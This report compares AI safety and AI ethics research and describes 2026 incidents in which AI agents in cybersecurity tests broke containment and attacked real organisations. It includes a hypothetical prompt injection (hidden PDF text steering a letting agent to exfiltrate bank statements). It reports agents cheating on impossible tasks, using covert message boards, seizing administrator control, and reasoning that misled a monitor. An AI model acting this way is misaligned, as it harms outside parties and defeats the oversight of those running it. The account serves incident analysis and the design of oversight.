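Ethics and safety research differ by degree in the evidence they use. In Silva and Oduro's count of conference papers, ethics researchers used data from participants and audits roughly ten times as often as safety researchers. But 68.5% of the ethics papers also relied on automated metrics.

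### An epistemic community

Ahmed, Jaźwińska, Ahlawat and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, describe AI safety as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They trace it to overlapping groups of people who were interested in effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good) or longtermism (which gives great moral weight to the far future), or who studied existential risk (threats to humanity's survival).

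Web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions hold the AI safety community together. A student might join a reading group, discover the forums, take a job at an AI company and keep reading safety papers that other forum members post. Funding also strengthens these ties. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund, the charity of a cryptocurrency exchange, supported many of the community's projects. The community survived when the exchange soon went bankrupt and the fund dissolved.

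A close community can start work quickly on a problem that established departments ignore. The subtitle of Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that these researchers have shed academia's baggage and perhaps some of its strengths. An assumption may go untested if a researcher, her reviewer and her funder all share it. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) takes Ahmed and colleagues' findings as a warning about such a monoculture and about heavy reliance on trust and reputation. It proposes requiring researchers to share their materials publicly so that outsiders can challenge their claims.

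None of this shows that AI safety is more closed than neighbouring fields. Ahmed and colleagues deliberately did not study the ethics community in depth. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) had already applied the term "epistemic community" to AI researchers in general, including those who campaign on ethics. People in AI ethics also dispute what counts as legitimate knowledge. *Epistemic Power, Objectivity and Gender in AI Ethics Labor* (Widder, 2024) drew on 75 interviews and found that some ethics practices had moved towards scholarly authority, automation and quantification while outsiders were attacking ethics as an obstacle to progress.

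### Who writes papers with whom

The best-known measurement of the gap between safety and ethics comes from Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They kept those that contained at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords, and had a language model remove the irrelevant ones. This left 6,442 papers. Each got a score:

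score = safety keywords ÷ (safety keywords + ethics keywords)

A score of 1 means "pure safety", 0 means "pure ethics", and anything in between is "mixed". An author's score combines those of their papers. Roytburg and Miller then built a network of the 4,564 authors who had at least two papers, with a link between any two who had written together, and measured its homophily, the tendency of people to work with their own kind:

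homophily = links within a group ÷ all links

The result was 83.1%. If two groups were equally large and people chose co-authors at random, we would expect about 50%.

High homophily can also arise by chance, so Roytburg and Miller compared the real network with two null models, which are artificial networks without the pattern under test. In one, they kept all the links but shuffled the safety and ethics labels among the authors. In the other, they gave each author the same number of links as before but to random people. They ran each procedure 1,000 times, and homophily was significantly higher in the real network than in either null model.

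Safety and ethics are somewhat separate, but probably less so than the figure of 83.1% suggests. Roytburg and Miller label 51% of the authors in the network as mixed. Links between the two groups must involve these mixed authors, although the paper describes the links as running between people who work exclusively on one side. If an exclusively safety author and an exclusively ethics author wrote a paper together, it would count towards both their scores, and at least one of them would no longer be exclusive. The published percentages for each group also fit together exactly if the calculation has only two groups, so it seems to assign mixed authors to one side or the other.

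Another problem is that the labels come from the same papers as the links. Two people who have written only the same two papers get identical scores, whatever the papers are about, so some homophily is guaranteed. Shuffling the labels removes this built-in similarity, so the comparison with the shuffled networks exaggerates how much people prefer their own side.

The keywords are crude. Roytburg and Miller tested them on 225 papers that they had labelled by hand. The lists found 91% of the safety papers and 80% of the ethics papers, but their false positive rates were 41% and 56%. The language model removed most of the false matches, and two human annotators agreed with its decisions more than 90% of the time. But the model only filtered papers, and the keywords still determined how the remaining ones were classified. "Explainability" and "validation" are safety keywords, and "transparency"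 is an ethics keyword. A paper on explaining loan refusals to applicants could easily count as safety, and a fairness paper that mentions validation could count as mixed. Such errors could raise or lower the measured separation.

Silva and Oduro, who define safety more narrowly, agreed with 81% of the ethics labels they checked but only 27% of the safety labels. Part of the gap Roytburg and Miller measured may therefore be between ethics and ordinary machine learning.

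The claim about bridges is weaker still. According to the abstract, 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between the two communities, but the detailed results are about authors. The 5% of authors with the most co-authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. With shuffled labels, the figure is 86.4%, so nearly all of this concentration is what we would expect in any network where a few people have a great many co-authors. The same applies to the evidence that these connections are fragile. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 100 best-connected authors, the paths through the top 1% disappeared, but this also happened in the artificial networks.

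Their figures on distance are more informative. Five steps of co-authorship connect 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5% when the labels are random. The gap is real but not huge. The figure is 23.6% for pairs of safety researchers and 15.0% for pairs of ethics researchers, so at this distance a typical ethics researcher is slightly better connected to safety researchers than to others in ethics. This looks more like one fairly dense community next to a scattered one than like two close-knit groups.

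### What researchers write about each other

People can read and use each other's work without writing papers together. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, therefore looked at the texts. They collected 1,775 ethics papers, from the two main ethics conferences, and 1,780 safety papers, including preprints from leading laboratories and researchers. A language model scored each paper from 1 to 4 on how directly it engages with the other field and on how far it combines the two fields' ideas. The scores place a paper in one of four modes:

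| Mode | Engages with the other field? | Combines ideas? | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Little | Little | 95.4% of the total |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Little | Yes | 72 |
| Critical bridging | Yes | Yes | 59 |
| Radical confrontation | Yes | Little | 32 |

Three quarters of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers never mentioned the other field. Confrontation was over four times as common in ethics papers (1.48%) as in safety papers (0.34%). Some ethics researchers, for example, argue that worries about losing control of AI assume abilities that deployed systems often lack. Coexistence and bridging were each about twice as common in safety papers.

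Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to deal with the tensions between the fields, but the scores behind the 95.4% figure can't show whether a researcher refused. Someone who writes about the internal features of a language model may have no reason to discuss hiring discrimination. We also can't tell whether 95.4% is unusually high for two neighbouring fields without a comparison, such as how often robotics papers discuss linguistics.

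The small categories are also uncertain. Human scores at first agreed only moderately with the model's, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for combining ideas. Agreement rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after the researchers read the model's reasons and revised their scores where they found them convincing, so the later figures are not an independent check. The researchers also reviewed every paper that the model first put in a rare mode, but only 100 of those it classed as disengaged. If 3% of the papers classed as disengaged belonged in the rare modes, about 100 papers would be missing from those modes, which contain only 163.

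The two fields meet mainly on questions of values, while most engineering work appears in papers that don't connect them. About 31% of bridging papers deal with moral reasoning, compared with 10% of disengaged papers. A typical bridging paper applies a training method from AI safety to the question of whose values a system should follow. Robustness to attack is a topic of 20% of disengaged papers, but none of the bridging or confrontation papers deals with it.

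The conflict also seems narrower than it is often made out to be. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used a model to classify the stance of the 163 papers on particular risks and remedies. The papers endorsed the risk or remedy in 71% of cases, accepted it with conditions in 26%, and rejected it in only 1.4%. Even people who engage with the other field, often critically, rarely deny that its problems exist, and disagree more about which problems should come first.

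### The distraction and scoping arguments

Critics often argue that AI safety is a distraction. As Roytburg and Miller summarise the argument, focusing on unlikely but extreme risks takes talent, money and attention away from harms that are already happening, mostly to marginalised people. On this view, those people must wait for justice until researchers have dealt with speculative future dangers.

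The critics can cite statements by some prominent figures. Silva and Oduro quote Max Tegmark, co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, who was asked in 2023 about harms such as biometric surveillance and replied that once we are all extinct, "all these other issues cease to even matter." Preventing extinction should take priority only if extinction is likely enough, and work on it now makes enough difference, to outweigh the certain harms. People who put the chance of extinction at one in ten and people who put it at one in a million will not settle their disagreement over priorities by comparing how bad the outcomes are.

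The distraction argument also relies on an unproven assumption, that the resources could have gone to present harms instead. A donor motivated by existential risk might otherwise have funded malaria nets, and a mathematician who works on the theory of agents might have gone into finance. Silva and Oduro's data show no obvious displacement in published research, since ethics kept a 5% to 7% share of accepted papers while safety grew. But legislators' time is much scarcer than conference space. If a parliament passes one AI law in five years, a law about catastrophic risk may well displace one about discrimination.

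The scoping argument, by contrast, is that ethics researchers criticise whole social systems and then make recommendations that engineers can't use. For example, an engineer told to make hiring software "just" doesn't know what to change, but one told to make it reject equally qualified men and women at the same rate can measure any gap between the two rates and try to close it.

This is too sweeping as a description of the ethics literature. In Silva and Oduro's count, 883 ethics papers deal mainly with fair allocation and 949 with privacy, and both subjects have a large technical literature. AI safety also has vague aims, such as aligning a system with "human values". The argument is fairer to calls for justice or inclusion that propose nothing more specific. Even then, the lack of a technical remedy doesn't make a criticism wrong. If the employer shouldn't be using software to reject people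 at all, no change to the model will solve the problem, and the employer should stop using it.

### Does the definition of safety leave out racial harm?

Silva and Oduro extend the dispute about priorities by drawing on the philosopher Sylvia Wynter, who argued that modern Western thought treats one kind of person, the white and wealthy man, as if he stood for all of humanity. They see something similar in the prevailing definition of AI safety, under which some people's suffering counts as a catastrophe and other people's counts merely as bias.

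Of the 2,182 papers they classified as safety, 8 mention race, none names Black communities, and only about one in nine mentions any harm to people or social groups. These low counts result partly from their sorting rules, which normally put work on social bias in language models under ethics. They acknowledge the problem and offer three measures meant to be independent of the labels. But one of these, the number of safety papers that mention race, clearly depends on which papers are labelled safety.

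Another count avoids the problem by selecting papers for their focus on race, whatever their label. Of these 254 papers, only 3 describe racial harm in the vocabulary of safety. Several papers found that safety measures, either filters for toxic language or the training that makes models harmless, disadvantaged speakers of African American English, but even these papers present the harm as an ethical problem.

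Silva and Oduro also repeat an argument by Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres that the movement's ideas descend partly from eugenics. A field's history may help explain what its members overlook, but counting papers doesn't test that claim.

One reply is that a narrow definition can be a division of labour. Cancer researchers do not neglect heart disease by leaving it to cardiologists, and racial harm has its own experts, methods and conferences. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh concede that keeping the fields apart lets each pursue its own lines of inquiry without a forced synthesis, but they warn that problems on the border may be neglected by both.

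The reply is reasonable for choosing research topics, but it fails in the dialect case. The people who build a filter are best placed to check whom it blocks, but if they consider that someone else's subject, the check may happen after release or never. The division also fails when only one side's findings can delay a product. Silva and Oduro note that most companies' safety frameworks have no trigger for discriminatory harm, though NVIDIA's and Cohere's cover it in some form.

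One could remove the problem by defining AI safety as any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, which would clearly include research on racial harm. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) examine this simple view in *What Is AI Safety?* and find it appealing but in tension with how people in the field talk. Redefining the term would not by itself change what researchers test, and Silva and Oduro do not want safety researchers to absorb work on race "on safety's existing terms".

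### How much AI safety is ordinary engineering?

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2025) object to narrowing AI safety in a different way, by tying it to existential risk. They worry that this puts off researchers who care about safety but doubt predictions of existential risk, and misleads the public about what the field does. To examine the field's actual work, they searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed research for AI papers that used words such as "safe", "robust" or "align". They selected 383 papers from the search, which ended in November 2023.

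The terms in these papers formed four clusters: human and social concerns such as trust and accountability, the safe control of agents that learn by trial and error, the reliability of classifiers when data are noisy, and attacks and defences. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh relate these to the protection of the public in aviation and medicine, to control theory, to reliability engineering and to cybersecurity. They conclude that AI safety naturally extends older work on technological safety.

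The review shows that many people work on safety problems without any commitment to ideas about extinction. But the search terms strongly influenced the result. "Robust" is a common word in statistics, which helps explain why noise and outliers were the most frequent risk. The databases also exclude the forums where much of the work on existential risk appears. The clusters show only that their topics are similar. An AI researcher and an aircraft engineer can both study reliability without reading the same books or accepting the same evidence. For example, the review found relatively little real-world testing of robots and other physical systems, although safety engineers rely heavily on tests under operating conditions.

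### One hijacked agent, four investigations

Suppose a letting agency uses an AI agent to handle applications for flats. The agent reads the documents, ranks the applicants and sends emails. One applicant hides instructions in white text in a PDF to rank him first and send him the other applicants' bank statements, and the agent follows them.

An AI safety researcher would first ask why the model followed instructions in a document instead of its user's, how often other models do the same, and whether the model hid what it had done. She might try to fix the problem with training or with a monitor that reads the agent's reasoning. She could easily overlook the agency's decision to let one program both read every bank statement and email strangers.

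A security specialist would notice that decision first. He would treat any outside text as hostile and assume that the model will sometimes fail. He could let the agent read applications but not send attachments, or let it send them only to approved addresses. These limits help even if nobody works out why the model obeyed. But he is looking for an intruder, and might stop investigating once this route is blocked. His list of attackers would be of little use if the agent later sent a bank statement to the wrong person by mistake.

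A safety engineer would investigate the accidental leak and the attack together, because in both cases private data left the agency and nothing stopped it. She would look at the whole sequence of events, including what the staff did. Perhaps an employee was supposed to approve each email but stopped reading them after two months without a problem. Her usual tools, such as past failure rates, work less well against an attacker who adapts.

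An ethics researcher would ask how the applicants were treated. They had to hand over their bank statements to be considered, and those who came second because of the attack may never find out or be able to complain. She would also check how the agent ranks people when nobody is attacking it. It might routinely put people with irregular incomes or foreign documents at the bottom, a harm that the other three could miss because the system is working as intended. Her findings might lead the agency to stop ranking people automatically, but the agency would not learn from them how to block the next hidden instruction.

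The remedies can also interfere with each other. Suppose the security specialist has the system reject any document with unusual formatting. This stops some hidden text but may also reject applicants whose papers come from abroad or from a cheap scanner. The specialist would see fewer attacks and count the filter as a success. To find the side effect, someone who knows about the filter has to compare the rejected applicants with the accepted ones.

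## Which organisations do which part of the work?

Whether anyone makes such a comparison depends on who employs the specialists and what they have access to. Anyone can attack a chatbot that is on the market, but only a developer can retrain its closed models or read its customers' conversations. In 2026, AI agents in several safety tests attacked real organisations, partly because of gaps between the people who designed, contained and monitored the tests.

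### Access and money

| Organisations | Main activities | Usual access | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind | All six except certification | Weights, training data, computing power, user traffic | Customers and investors |
| Government institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Red-teaming, adversarial testing, risk-capability analysis | Released models, and unreleased ones by agreement, sometimes with filters off | Taxpayers |
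| Independent evaluators, such as METR and Apollo Research | Risk-capability analysis, including propensity tests | Released models, plus whatever a developer agrees to show | Donors, and in some cases developers |
| Testing contractors, such as Irregular and Gray Swan | Red-teaming, adversarial testing, capability tests | Often unreleased models with reduced safeguards | Developers, and sometimes governments |
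| Universities | New methods of attack, training and detection | Open-weight models and public products | Research grants |
| Grant-makers, such as Coefficient Giving | None directly, but they choose which work to fund | None | Wealthy donors |
| Standards bodies, such as ISO | Writing the requirements that certifiers apply | None | Members, and sales of the standards |

The table is a simplification. For example, government institutes also do some research on training, and one took part in O'Brien and colleagues' experiments with filtered data. Institutes in Singapore, Japan and South Korea also work with AISI through an international network. In one joint exercise on AI agents, Singapore led tests in nine languages for fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and AISI led the cybersecurity tests. The main aim was to learn how to test agents, and the scores mattered less.

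The companies that develop the leading models do almost all of the safety training on them, because it requires the weights and a great deal of computing power. University researchers try out their training methods on much smaller models, and the results may not carry over. Testing is far easier from outside, which probably helps explain why so many independent groups do it. But an outsider who finds a failure in a closed model can't fix it, so the developer has to want the help, as Anthropic did when it invited AISI and CAISI to test its safeguards. Anthropic says their work materially improved the security of its systems.

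Developers also choose and pay many of their testers. Irregular, for example, tests models' hacking abilities for several leading developers. According to its *Addressing Recent Incidents*, the usual job involves running at least thousands of simulations across several models, typically within 48 to 72 hours. That speed suits a developer with a release date, and a contractor that asked for three more weeks to check its test environments might lose the work to a faster competitor.

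### Six days at OpenAI

Refusing payment makes a tester more independent, but the developer still controls access. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let two people from METR and one from Redwood Research investigate at its offices for a total of six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms. METR took no fee, although it accepted the free computing credits mentioned earlier. OpenAI set the dates that the investigators could examine, and its own response and planned repairs were out of scope. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report except the basic terms of the work. METR states that the report notes every omission important to its conclusions.

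The choice of data mattered at least as much as the redactions. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit and provided about 285 records of what individual agents did and wrote, picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators asked how OpenAI had built its datasets and pointed out that the datasets were incomplete, and OpenAI invited them back twice. On the last visit it supplied 1,196 records, picked by a simple search for agents that had used the main communication channel. OpenAI deserves credit for this, but it did not have to extend the visit, and an investigation that ended after two days would have relied on the narrower selection.

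METR also admits that it knew its report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders again, and that this concern affected some of its editing and redaction decisions. It stands by its conclusions. The admission is unusually frank, but readers can't tell which passages the concern affected.

### A new tester for children's products

The non-profit Common Sense Media announced the Youth AI Safety Institute in May 2026. Duffy reports in *Child safety lab launching ‘independent crash testing’ for AI tools* that the institute will start with $20 million a year from the OpenAI Foundation, Anthropic, Pinterest, the Walton Family Foundation and other donors. It plans to red-team AI products that young people use, publish guides for parents, and write safety benchmarks that companies can adopt. Most existing outside testers concentrate on risks to society as a whole, so parents have had little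 information to help them choose between products.

According to Common Sense, the funders have no say in the institute's operation or research. If it keeps that promise, no funder can soften a report, but a funder can still stop paying after an unfavourable one. That risk depends on how much of the budget comes from AI companies and how long they have committed to provide it. Duffy does not report how much each funder gives. Common Sense has published critical assessments of AI products before, including ChatGPT and Grok. If the institute judges its funders' products as bluntly, that will be an early sign of independence.

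This is still a better arrangement than a developer hiring someone to test its own product. The institute's funding comes from several sources, its results are public, and companies can't easily block its work because it can test publicly available products. But it mostly finds problems after children have started using a product, and it can't see how real conversations develop over months unless a company or family shares them.

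If companies adopt the benchmarks as planned, developers may train their models on the published questions. The institute could reduce this problem by keeping some questions private and replacing them often.

### Three alerts at OpenAI

The Hugging Face breach happened during a test of hacking ability. OpenAI had switched off some of the usual safeguards for the test, so safety depended heavily on keeping the agents contained. The test used a benchmark called ExploitGym, and some of the tasks were impossible. The ExploitGym paper estimates that about 30% to 40% of the benchmark's target programs can't be exploited in the intended way. According to METR, agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and the attack seems mainly to have been an attempt to learn how the automatic scorer worked.

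OpenAI's technical report gives the sequence of events:

- Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and found cases of agents reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and saw that the agents were using a shared internal service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.
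- On 5 July, after the service had failed, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took it offline, made repairs and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July.
- From 11 to 13 July, agents broke into Hugging Face's systems.
- On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that it had suffered an intrusion. OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected.
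- On 19 July, another alert, about activity inside OpenAI's own infrastructure, led to a wider investigation. OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July that its agents were probably involved.

Three weeks passed between the June alert and the decision to stop the tests. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. The responders found the message board by investigating the first alert, so a shortage of staff does not seem to have been the main problem. They were looking for intruders, and a hacking test gave them an innocent explanation for suspicious traffic. A researcher who studies how models behave would have been more likely to ask why agents that OpenAI meant to isolate were communicating with each other.

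That explanation is partly a guess, but OpenAI's account fits it. The company writes that the leaders responsible for detection and response did not see the significance of the agents' communication in early July, and that such behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. Another team had noticed similar activity in May, so people in different parts of the company each had some of the evidence.

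The repair in July had the same weakness. The engineers treated the problem as a broken service, blocking the routes the agents had used and telling the outside supplier about the flaw in its software. The agents still had impossible tasks and a strong tendency to look for ways around obstacles, and they reached the internet again within about a day of the restart.

### One contractor, several developers

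OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July led Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. All six runs took place in environments that Irregular had built. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding with Irregular and says that neither company knew about the open connection.

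Another part of the explanation comes from Irregular, whose engineers, for one scenario, invented a company name that turned out to match a real website. In nearly all runs the models stayed inside the simulation, but in a few they went after the real site. Although the instructions included the addresses of the simulated target, they did not forbid the models to go elsewhere. Anthropic later confirmed that none of its instructions had said which systems were off limits.

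Both companies could have caught this. Anthropic says several measures might have helped, including checking the internet connection before the test, monitoring the runs live and reviewing the records more thoroughly. It had generally reviewed only a sample of the records afterwards. Only 6 of the 141,006 runs were harmful, so a random 1% sample would have had about a 6% chance (1 − 0.99⁶) of including any of them, and even a 10% sample would more likely than not have missed all six. Automatic filtering would not have been an easy substitute because, as Irregular points out, a hacking test is full of activity that looks like an attack, so the filter has to distinguish attacks that belong to the exercise from those that don't.

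Anthropic began its review on 23 July, stopped its cyber tests the same day and notified Irregular and the three organisations on 27 July. The two organisations it reached had not noticed anything. The office of US House Rep. Casar complained in a letter to Anthropic that the earliest incident had gone undetected for about three months and that nothing suggested the company's own systems would ever have found it. In August, while collecting records for METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident that its first search had missed. It dated from January 2026, so the delay was actually longer than three months. A later search of about 481 million records found no others as serious.

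Two other Irregular customers, OpenAI and Meta, also said that their models had reached the public internet during Irregular's tests and attacked outside networks, according to the news site The Record. Irregular has not said how many incidents there were in total. Its account and Anthropic's don't quite match, because Irregular traces the problem to a single scenario, while Anthropic describes a different scenario for each of its first three incidents.

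When several developers hire the same contractor, one faulty environment can affect them all. The contractor is also the first that could notice the pattern, but its customers are rivals, and what it learns from testing their unreleased models is confidential. Irregular waited for its customers to make public statements before publishing its own account. That was considerate towards the customers, but a poor way to warn anyone else who might be using a similar test.

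### Who was responsible for what

AISI had its own incident in the same period, which Anthropic says AISI reported on 4 August. AISI's *Incident Report* describes sustained, unsanctioned action by AI agents against real people and organisations during a routine cyber test. In this case, AISI had intentionally provided the internet connection to see what the models could do under permissive conditions. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that AISI had disabled some safeguards and that nobody had explicitly told the agents what they must not do online.

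| Function | Hugging Face breach | Irregular's tests of Claude | AISI's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test design | OpenAI ran a benchmark with many impossible tasks | Irregular built the scenarios; Anthropic's instructions set no limits on where to search | AISI, without explicit prohibitions |
| Containment | OpenAI's research infrastructure | Irregular's environment, which both companies wrongly believed was closed | Open internet by choice |
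| Monitoring | OpenAI's security staff, who saw signs but let the test continue | Both companies could have watched more closely | AISI, which found the incident and ended the tests |
| Notification | Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself; OpenAI confirmed the link later | Anthropic told the victims after its review | AISI declared an incident and later published a report |

AISI's case shows that putting these functions in one organisation does not guarantee safety. AISI both chose the test conditions and ran the test, and its agents still acted against outsiders. Combining the functions helps only if the people who remove one protection check whether the remaining ones are enough.

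The division of responsibility also affects what people think went wrong. In July, Anthropic called its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models seemed to believe they were in a simulation. It later withdrew the strong version of that claim. When its researchers edited the evidence shown to Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most serious case, to make it clearer that the internet was real, the model mostly carried on. The researchers now describe biased reasoning and recklessness as part of the cause. A company that had accepted the first explanation would have fixed the network without changing the training.

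### What the organisations changed

OpenAI's August 2026 plan tries to join different functions by adding a procedure for misaligned behaviour to the company's existing incident plan. The procedure will define which behaviour must trigger a response, which teams must take part and who may pause a test or approve its restart. OpenAI says it may need specialists in alignment, safety, security and post-training. If the procedure works, a discovery like the one on 27 June should reach someone who understands why it matters. But the report describes much of this as work in progress, including the triggers and a tool for quickly stopping every run of a particular test. *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), from the advisory firm IANS, adds that the report leaves open what standards and controls the whole industry should adopt.

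OpenAI has also extended its monitoring of models' written reasoning, previously focused on internal coding, to training and tests. It says the current monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, which is plausible because many of the agents wrote openly that the attack was outside their task. Anthropic's results are less reassuring. It found that its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour in its incidents, but that a separate monitor that reviews reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the environment was simulated.

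Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks every outside organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow a set of rules. Tests have no internet access by default, and someone verifies this before every evaluation. Testers also check that the task is solvable and let the model try to escape under supervision first. The model's instructions must forbid actions outright ("You should not access the internet") rather than describe the environment, since a description can be wrong. The live monitor receives the limits of the exercise so that it can distinguish permitted attacks from forbidden ones and end the run.

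Anthropic has also applied the lessons to its pre-release tests, which now include a misconfigured exercise with no permitted solution, a situation it had never tested before. In a simulated version, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. That is an improvement, but with a 30% failure rate, safety still depends mainly on containment. Both figures are also uncertain because models may behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested.

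Extra staff alone would probably not have prevented the incidents. In April, before it knew about any of them, Anthropic had started a large security drive, moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Anthropic admits that this effort missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all." The engineers were strengthening the company's own systems, while the faulty tests ran on systems belonging to someone else. Anthropic's safeguards against biological weapons had a similar gap. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that filters built to block help with such weapons did not cover conversations with contractors for eleven months.

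Irregular plans to use both remedies. It is adding people by expanding manual review of model behaviour and setting up an internal team to challenge its assumptions about containment. It also wants to document each test's setup with the customer, which addresses the original misunderstanding. CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* notes that the company gives few details about the fixes it has already made.

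The terms for outside investigations have also changed. METR's agreement with Anthropic lasts eight weeks and can be extended if both agree. It gives METR access to records from outside the period of the incidents and allows Anthropic's employees to share confidential information. These terms are much closer to what METR says it needs. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation should also cover whether training caused the behaviour and whether the developer's planned remedies would work, which could take weeks or months. OpenAI's terms had excluded the remedies from investigation.

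These changes mostly connect teams within one company, or a company with its own testers. Anthropic's rules apply when Irregular tests Claude, but another customer may ask for different ones. Irregular calls for clearer ways to coordinate and share information between organisations. If it found another fault in a test it runs for three competing developers, it would have to work out with each separately what it could tell the other two.

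## What institutions would a unified AI safety field need?

Irregular's customers could solve its problem with a single, fairly modest agreement on what it may tell all of them. That would connect a small part of the field without merging any organisations. In 2026, company leaders, researchers and governments proposed much larger changes, including common standards, shared testers and new regulators. By early December, most of these were still plans or pledges.

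### Three meanings of "unified"

People who want a unified field may have quite different things in mind:

- Shared terms and measures. Everyone means the same thing by "dangerous capability" and scores a test in the same way, but each group works on what it likes.
- Coordinated work. Groups also divide up tasks, pass on their findings and respond together when something goes wrong.
- A single authority. One body makes decisions for everyone, such as whether a company may release a model.

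Even sharing a measure takes work. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity as a common measure of how capable a model is, according to Asianet Newsable's *After Blockbuster Anthropic IPO, OpenAI Wants AI Rivals To Agree*. He wants developers to promise not to cross limits based on perplexity and other measurements until people can understand and monitor AI behaviour better. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts the next token in a text, and a lower score is better:

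perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N)

Each p is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next, and N is the number of tokens. A perplexity of 20 means that the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens. But models split text into tokens differently. If two models predict a text equally well overall, but one splits it into 1,000 tokens and scores 20 while the other splits it into 1,500, the second will score about 7.4 (20 to the power of 1,000/1,500). Developers would have to agree on a text and a common unit, such as the character, before a perplexity limit meant the same thing for all of them.

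Coordinated work requires agreed measures and a promise to act on them. *Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga, 2023) sketches one version. When a model fails a set of tests for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses certain research and development. Other developers learn of the result and pause related work. They resume only after someone has analysed the capability, put precautions in place and confirmed that the model meets certain safety thresholds. The scheme doesn't need a central authority, but each developer has to believe that its rivals have paused.

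Such a scheme has some basis in companies' existing policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists conditions for halting a model's deployment or development among the elements these policies share. Each company still sets its own conditions, so a test result that leads one company to halt may not lead another to do so.

The heads of the leading companies disagree about who should regulate them. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a federal agency like the one that regulates US aviation, which could block releases from its first day. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind prefers something like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body through which US brokers regulate themselves under government supervision.

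### What each kind of unity requires

| Function | Shared terms and measures | Coordinated work | Single authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common definitions | Essential | Essential | Essential, with binding force |
| Test standards | Essential | Essential where one group acts on another's results | Essential, with pass marks |
| Secure access to models and records | Useful for checking the measures | Essential | Essential and compulsory |
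| Incident reporting | A common format is enough | Essential | Essential and compulsory |
| Accreditation of testers | Optional | Useful, so that groups can trust each other's results | Essential |
| Independent funding | A small amount, to maintain the measures | Needed for whoever passes on warnings | Essential |
| Professional training | Useful | Useful | Essential for examiners |
| Peer-reviewed venues | Essential | Useful | Needed so that outsiders can criticise the tests |
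| A way to settle disputes | Debate in print | Mediation | Rulings, with a right of appeal |

Shared measures are the easiest way to unify the field, and they do little harm if they are wrong, because anyone can ignore them. An authority needs all nine functions. Without good tests, it will block safe models or approve dangerous ones. If it has no appeals process, companies will take their complaints to politicians.

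Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, recalls that the US Commerce Department imposed export controls after Anthropic released its Fable 5 model, which forced the company to disable it. The White House then put similar pressure on OpenAI. The government later lifted both restrictions after informal negotiations, so other developers had no published ruling to show them what to do differently.

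### The proposals in December 2026

OpenAI confirmed on 15 September 2026 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). Almost everything else about the plan comes from unnamed sources. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027. Its provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). As of early December, the companies do not appear to have announced a launch or a chief executive.

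李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* gives the fullest public summary of that report. SAFA would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents, work out what the companies' voluntary promises mean in practice, and accredit auditors. The working group had not decided whether SAFA should run tests itself, or how to divide that work with CAISI, the US government's testing institute. Meta and many developers of open models would probably be outside the first round of assessments.

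It is also unclear what SAFA could do to a company that broke its rules. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, writes that reports have not described any enforcement powers. If SAFA has none, it can publish a critical finding, but the company can respond by leaving.

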